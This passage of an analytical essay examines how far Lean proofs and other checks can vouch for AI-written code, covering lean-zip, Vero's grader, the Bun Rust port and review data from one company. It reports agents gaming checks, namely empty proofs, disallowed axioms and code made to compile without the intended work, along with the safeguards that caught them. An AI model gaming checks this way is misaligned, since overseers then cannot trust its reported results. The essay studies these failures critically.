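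A proof checker confirms that a statement follows from its definitions and assumptions. It has no way to tell whether anybody wanted that statement. Take the ledger's original transfer function, with which Alice could create money by paying herself. A checker would accept a proof of each of these theorems about it:

- The total stays constant in every transfer that leaves the total as it was. The theorem assumes what it should prove.
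- The total stays constant whenever x is both larger and smaller than the sender's balance. No transfer fits this description, so none can contradict the theorem.
- The total stays constant, where the definition of "total" is a placeholder that always gives 0 and that nobody replaced. The theorem says only that 0 = 0.

All three can be honest mistakes. *EconCSLib* (2026) describes a project that uses AI to formalise research in economics and computing in Lean. The most common problem so far has been mismatches between the formal statements and the original papers. In the example it gives, the formal statement assumes a claim that the proof should establish.

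A single misunderstanding can also enter both the specification and the code. If an agent takes "charge a fee of 1 for every transfer" to mean that the receiver pays, it may write a specification and a function that both charge the receiver. De Moura observes that testing finds nothing when the tests and the code share a wrong assumption, and he argues that proving makes every assumption explicit. Proving does expose unstated assumptions that the proof needs. But in this example the specification states the wrong assumption and the code follows it, so the proof would succeed.

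### Two functions that copy their input

De Moura's main example is lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the non-profit organisation that develops Lean, asked Claude to produce it, with little guidance and no special tools. Claude first wrote a readable implementation, which passed zlib's existing tests. It then stated and proved several properties. Work on a faster version, with a proof that it matches the readable one, was still under way when de Moura wrote.

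The main theorem, that decompressing compressed data returns the original, covers any data smaller than 1 GB at every compression level. Functions that return their input unchanged satisfy it:

```
compress(data, level) = data
decompress(data)      = data
```

Substituting the first definition into the theorem gives decompress(data) = data, which is the second definition. The proof takes one line and covers every input, but the code doesn't compress anything. A pair of functions that reversed the bytes and then reversed them back would also satisfy the theorem, as would a pair that used a private format no other program could read. The theorem does not cover files produced by other programs, which are most of what a decompressor receives.

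No program could meet an added requirement that compress always make the data smaller. There are 2^n files of n bits but only 2^n − 1 shorter ones, so two different files would have to share a compressed version, and decompress could not return both. A better theorem would define the compressed format and require decompress to decode every valid file as the format specifies. That definition would be much longer than the theorem about lean-zip, and someone would have to check it against zlib's published standard.

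The evidence that lean-zip compresses data therefore comes mostly from outside the main theorem. Claude also proved that data survives a round trip through DEFLATE, the compression method that zlib uses, and through the gzip file format. These theorems have the same form as the main one, so functions that just copy their input would satisfy them. The tests do more to rule out copying, because such functions would fail any test that decompresses a file compressed by the original library. De Moura says the tests confirmed that the two versions behave the same way, but tests can confirm this only for the inputs they contain. People can also read the implementation and see that it follows DEFLATE.

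Claude chose the 1 GB limit because it could not complete the proof without some bound on the number of steps. De Moura expects a human engineer would have removed the limit. A presentation by Lean in June 2026 gives a newer theorem in which the caller sets the maximum output size, and the guarantee holds for any data up to that size. Anyone who read the first theorem could see the limit, but someone who had heard only that lean-zip was "verified" would not know that the guarantee did not cover a 2 GB file.

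### Where the later faults lay

In April 2026, the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described a search for faults in lean-zip. Its author removed the theorems and documentation, so that they would not discourage the search, and gave the task to a Claude agent. The agent used fuzzing, which means running a program on many altered inputs and watching for crashes. In about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the code more than 105 million times.

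They found two faults. One was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every Lean program while it runs. To reserve memory for an array, the runtime adds 24 bytes to the requested size. If the request is close to 2^64 bytes, the sum wraps around to a small number, and the program then writes far more data than the reserved space can hold. The other fault was in lean-zip's archive parser, which accepted the size stated in a file without checking it. A 156-byte file with a stated size of several exabytes could make the program run out of memory and crash. Both faults were outside the verified code, since the runtime is part of the trusted base and no theorems had been proved about the parser.

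The fuzzers found no memory faults in lean-zip's own code. The blog post credits verification for this, but the round-trip theorem explains only part of it. The Lean language prevents most memory faults in ordinary Lean programs, and the archive parser also had no memory faults of its own. Fuzzers that detect crashes would also probably miss a decompressor that silently returned the wrong bytes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that lean-zip is hard to crash, but weaker evidence that its output is correct.

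### Safeguards against empty proofs

Several safeguards can catch a proof that establishes less than it appears to, and Ye and colleagues built some of them into Vero. People approved the specifications before any agent started work, and the grader kept them fixed. The grader took only the parts that an agent was allowed to write and inserted them into a fresh copy of the project, discarding any other changes the agent had made.

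The grader then listed the axioms behind each proof. It rejected proofs that used any axiom other than Lean's three standard ones and those that the people who prepared the repository had approved. Next, a set of rules and a language model searched the agent's own definitions for any that would make a specification true whatever the program did. Ordinary tests cannot replace this step. In one submission from Vero's development, the program matched the reference version's answers on 20,440 generated graphs, but the proofs were empty.

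A further safeguard is to recheck the proof with a separately written checker, since two independent programs are less likely to share a bug. Lean has several, including two written in Rust and one in Lean itself. They lower the risk but don't remove it. Brossard (2026) reports in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* that in July 2026 a false proof passed Lean's own checker, its list of axioms and one independent checker, and that Lean's developers fixed the fault in their daily test versions within days.

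These methods test whether a proof is genuine, but not whether the specification is right. Freezing a specification helps only if somebody has approved it first. One remedy is to have different authors write the specification and the code. De Moura goes further and wants the verifier to come from a different vendor than the AI, because a company that supplied both would have a conflict of interest. Separate authors are less likely to make the same mistake, but two copies of the same model may still misread a request in the same way.

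### What Vero's grader called cheating

Ye and colleagues report that, among the specifications Vero's best agent left unproved, about a third failed because the project didn't build, and that the grader rejected another 14% as cheating.

"Cheating" is too harsh a word for many of these cases. When the grader rejected a proof because of its axioms, the most common reason was that the agent had used a legitimate Lean command on a true claim. The command runs compiled code to test every case, so accepting the result means trusting the compiler as well as Lean's small checker. In the repository for Base58, a way of writing data with 58 symbols, a typical claim is that each symbol decodes to the number it stands for, which is easy to confirm by trying all 58. The grader rejected 28 of the agent's 53 results there because they depended on this command.

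Across all agents and both versions of the task, the grader rejected 368 of about 21,600 results (roughly 1.7%) because of their axioms. This shows that agents under pressure to finish a proof will sometimes submit work that compiles but falls short of what people asked for, so a project shouldn't accept a proof just because it compiles. The count alone doesn't show how often agents meant to deceive the grader. Automated checks can easily detect the rejected shortcuts, unlike a misread request.

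### What people still have to read

The best argument for the premise is that people can skip the proofs if they read everything else. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026), which describes an AI-assisted geometry project, argues that AI systems will soon write far more proofs than people can review line by line. Trust would then have to rest on a small checker, automatically generated lists of axioms, and people who carefully check the definitions and theorem statements.

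Even this can be a lot of reading, because the meaning of a one-line theorem may depend on many definitions. *Lean Atlas* (2026) presents a tool that collects the parts of a project that could affect what a chosen theorem means. In a project about Brownian motion, the random movement of particles, the tool found 227 such parts for the main theorem. A reviewer could skip the rest, but a mistake in any of the 227 might change what the theorem means.

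*EconCSLib* makes the comparison easier. Its review page shows each statement from the original paper next to the Lean version and a translation of that version back into ordinary mathematical notation, written by a language model that has not seen the paper. If the translation differs from the original, the reviewer knows where to look. The project records who approved each statement and stores a digital fingerprint of the approved text, which makes later changes visible. *EconCSLib* still calls the comparison the key bottleneck in its work.

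Preparing a repository for Vero took people from several hours to a few days, much of it spent choosing the source code and reviewing definitions and specifications. Vero has between three and four specifications per function and dozens per repository on average, so the reviewers could not have spent very long on each one. They missed several errors, which agents later exposed.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

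*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) shows how much code agents can now produce for people to check. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and its developers wrote most of it in the language Zig. They kept having to fix memory errors, many of which the Rust compiler would have prevented. In May 2026, Sumner used Claude to translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust. Claude took 11 days, writing about 1,300 lines a minute at its peak, and Sumner estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a year.

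Nobody proved the new version correct, and no person could have read all of it in that time. Sumner relied on three other checks:

- Bun's test suite contains a million assertions, or individual checks. It is written in TypeScript, so the same tests work for the Zig and Rust versions.
- At least two other copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the change itself, without the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to assume that it was wrong.
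- Sumner watched the output. When he saw a recurring fault, he changed the instructions that had led to it instead of correcting the code by hand. At one stage, for example, agents were making the code compile without doing the work he had intended, and he added a rule for the reviewers to reject such changes.

The Rust version has been part of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, since 17 June. Sumner says barely anyone noticed. Willison (2026) examined his copy of Claude Code and found a version of Bun newer than the latest public release, which supports the claim that Anthropic had shipped the Rust version. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so his account is not independent. Even if few people noticed the change, the Rust version may still contain errors that users have not yet run into.

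A port is an unusually easy case for anyone who wants to read only specifications, because the specification is just that the new program must do what the old one did. Proving this would still require formal definitions of both Zig and Rust, and exceptions for the memory errors that the port was supposed to remove. A new program of the same size would not have such a short specification.

### Review at a company that doubled its output

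*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied how human review changed at one software company when AI increased the amount of code. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests (proposed sets of changes) per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

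| | Early period | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests with no human review rose from about 11% to about 32%. Because the total also grew, the number with no human review increased about ninefold.

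The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers had a fairly fixed amount of time for careful reading and quickly approved most of the extra work. If the company had asked them to approve specifications instead of code, many might have approved those without comment too.

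Less human review did not obviously lower quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. He and his colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects. They also say the company was unusually favourable to AI tools, with no limit on spending, so other companies may see smaller increases. Because developers chose when to start using AI, the study cannot show exactly how much of the growth AI caused, but reviewers had to deal with the extra changes either way.

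### How long specifications are

If people read only specifications, how much they save depends on how long the specifications are. Heiser's figures for four verified systems give the length of each specification as a share of the code:

- CertiKOS: 22%
- SeKVM: 45%
- Ironclad: 50%
- seL4: 58%

Reading a specification instead of the code reduces the amount to read by a factor of between two and seven. For Cedar, the policy language from Amazon Web Services, the Lean model that serves as a specification is about 14% as long as the Rust code for the same components. The specification of seL4 is only 3% as long as its proof, but before AI, reviewers read the code and not the proof, so the comparison with code is the better measure of how much reading is saved.

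At the shares in the list, a program as large as Bun would have about 115,000 to 309,000 lines of specification. Someone who read 500 lines an hour for 40 hours a week would need about six to fifteen weeks to read it, compared with 27 for the code. The reading speed is invented, and nobody knows whether the proportions for small kernels would hold for Bun. A line of formal specification may also take much longer to understand than a line of code.

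At the company that He and colleagues studied, each reviewer had twice as many pull requests as before, and the median pull request was 1.7 times as long, so reviewers faced roughly 3.5 times as many changed lines. Specifications would have to be no more than about 29% as long as the code to bring the amount of reading back to its earlier level. Cedar's model and the CertiKOS specification are short enough, but the other three are not.

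The saving could be larger than these ratios suggest, because many changes don't alter the specification. If an agent makes the ledger faster and proves that it still meets an approved specification, nobody needs to read anything new. General properties such as memory safety also need no separate specification for each program. At the company, however, the types of change that increased fastest were those most likely to require someone to read a new or corrected specification. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, pull requests per developer grew 1.8 times overall, 2.1 times for new features and 2.6 times for bug fixes. A new feature needs a new specification. Proofs might have prevented some of the bugs, but if verified code still needs a fix, the specification may well have been wrong or incomplete, and somebody has to read the corrected one.
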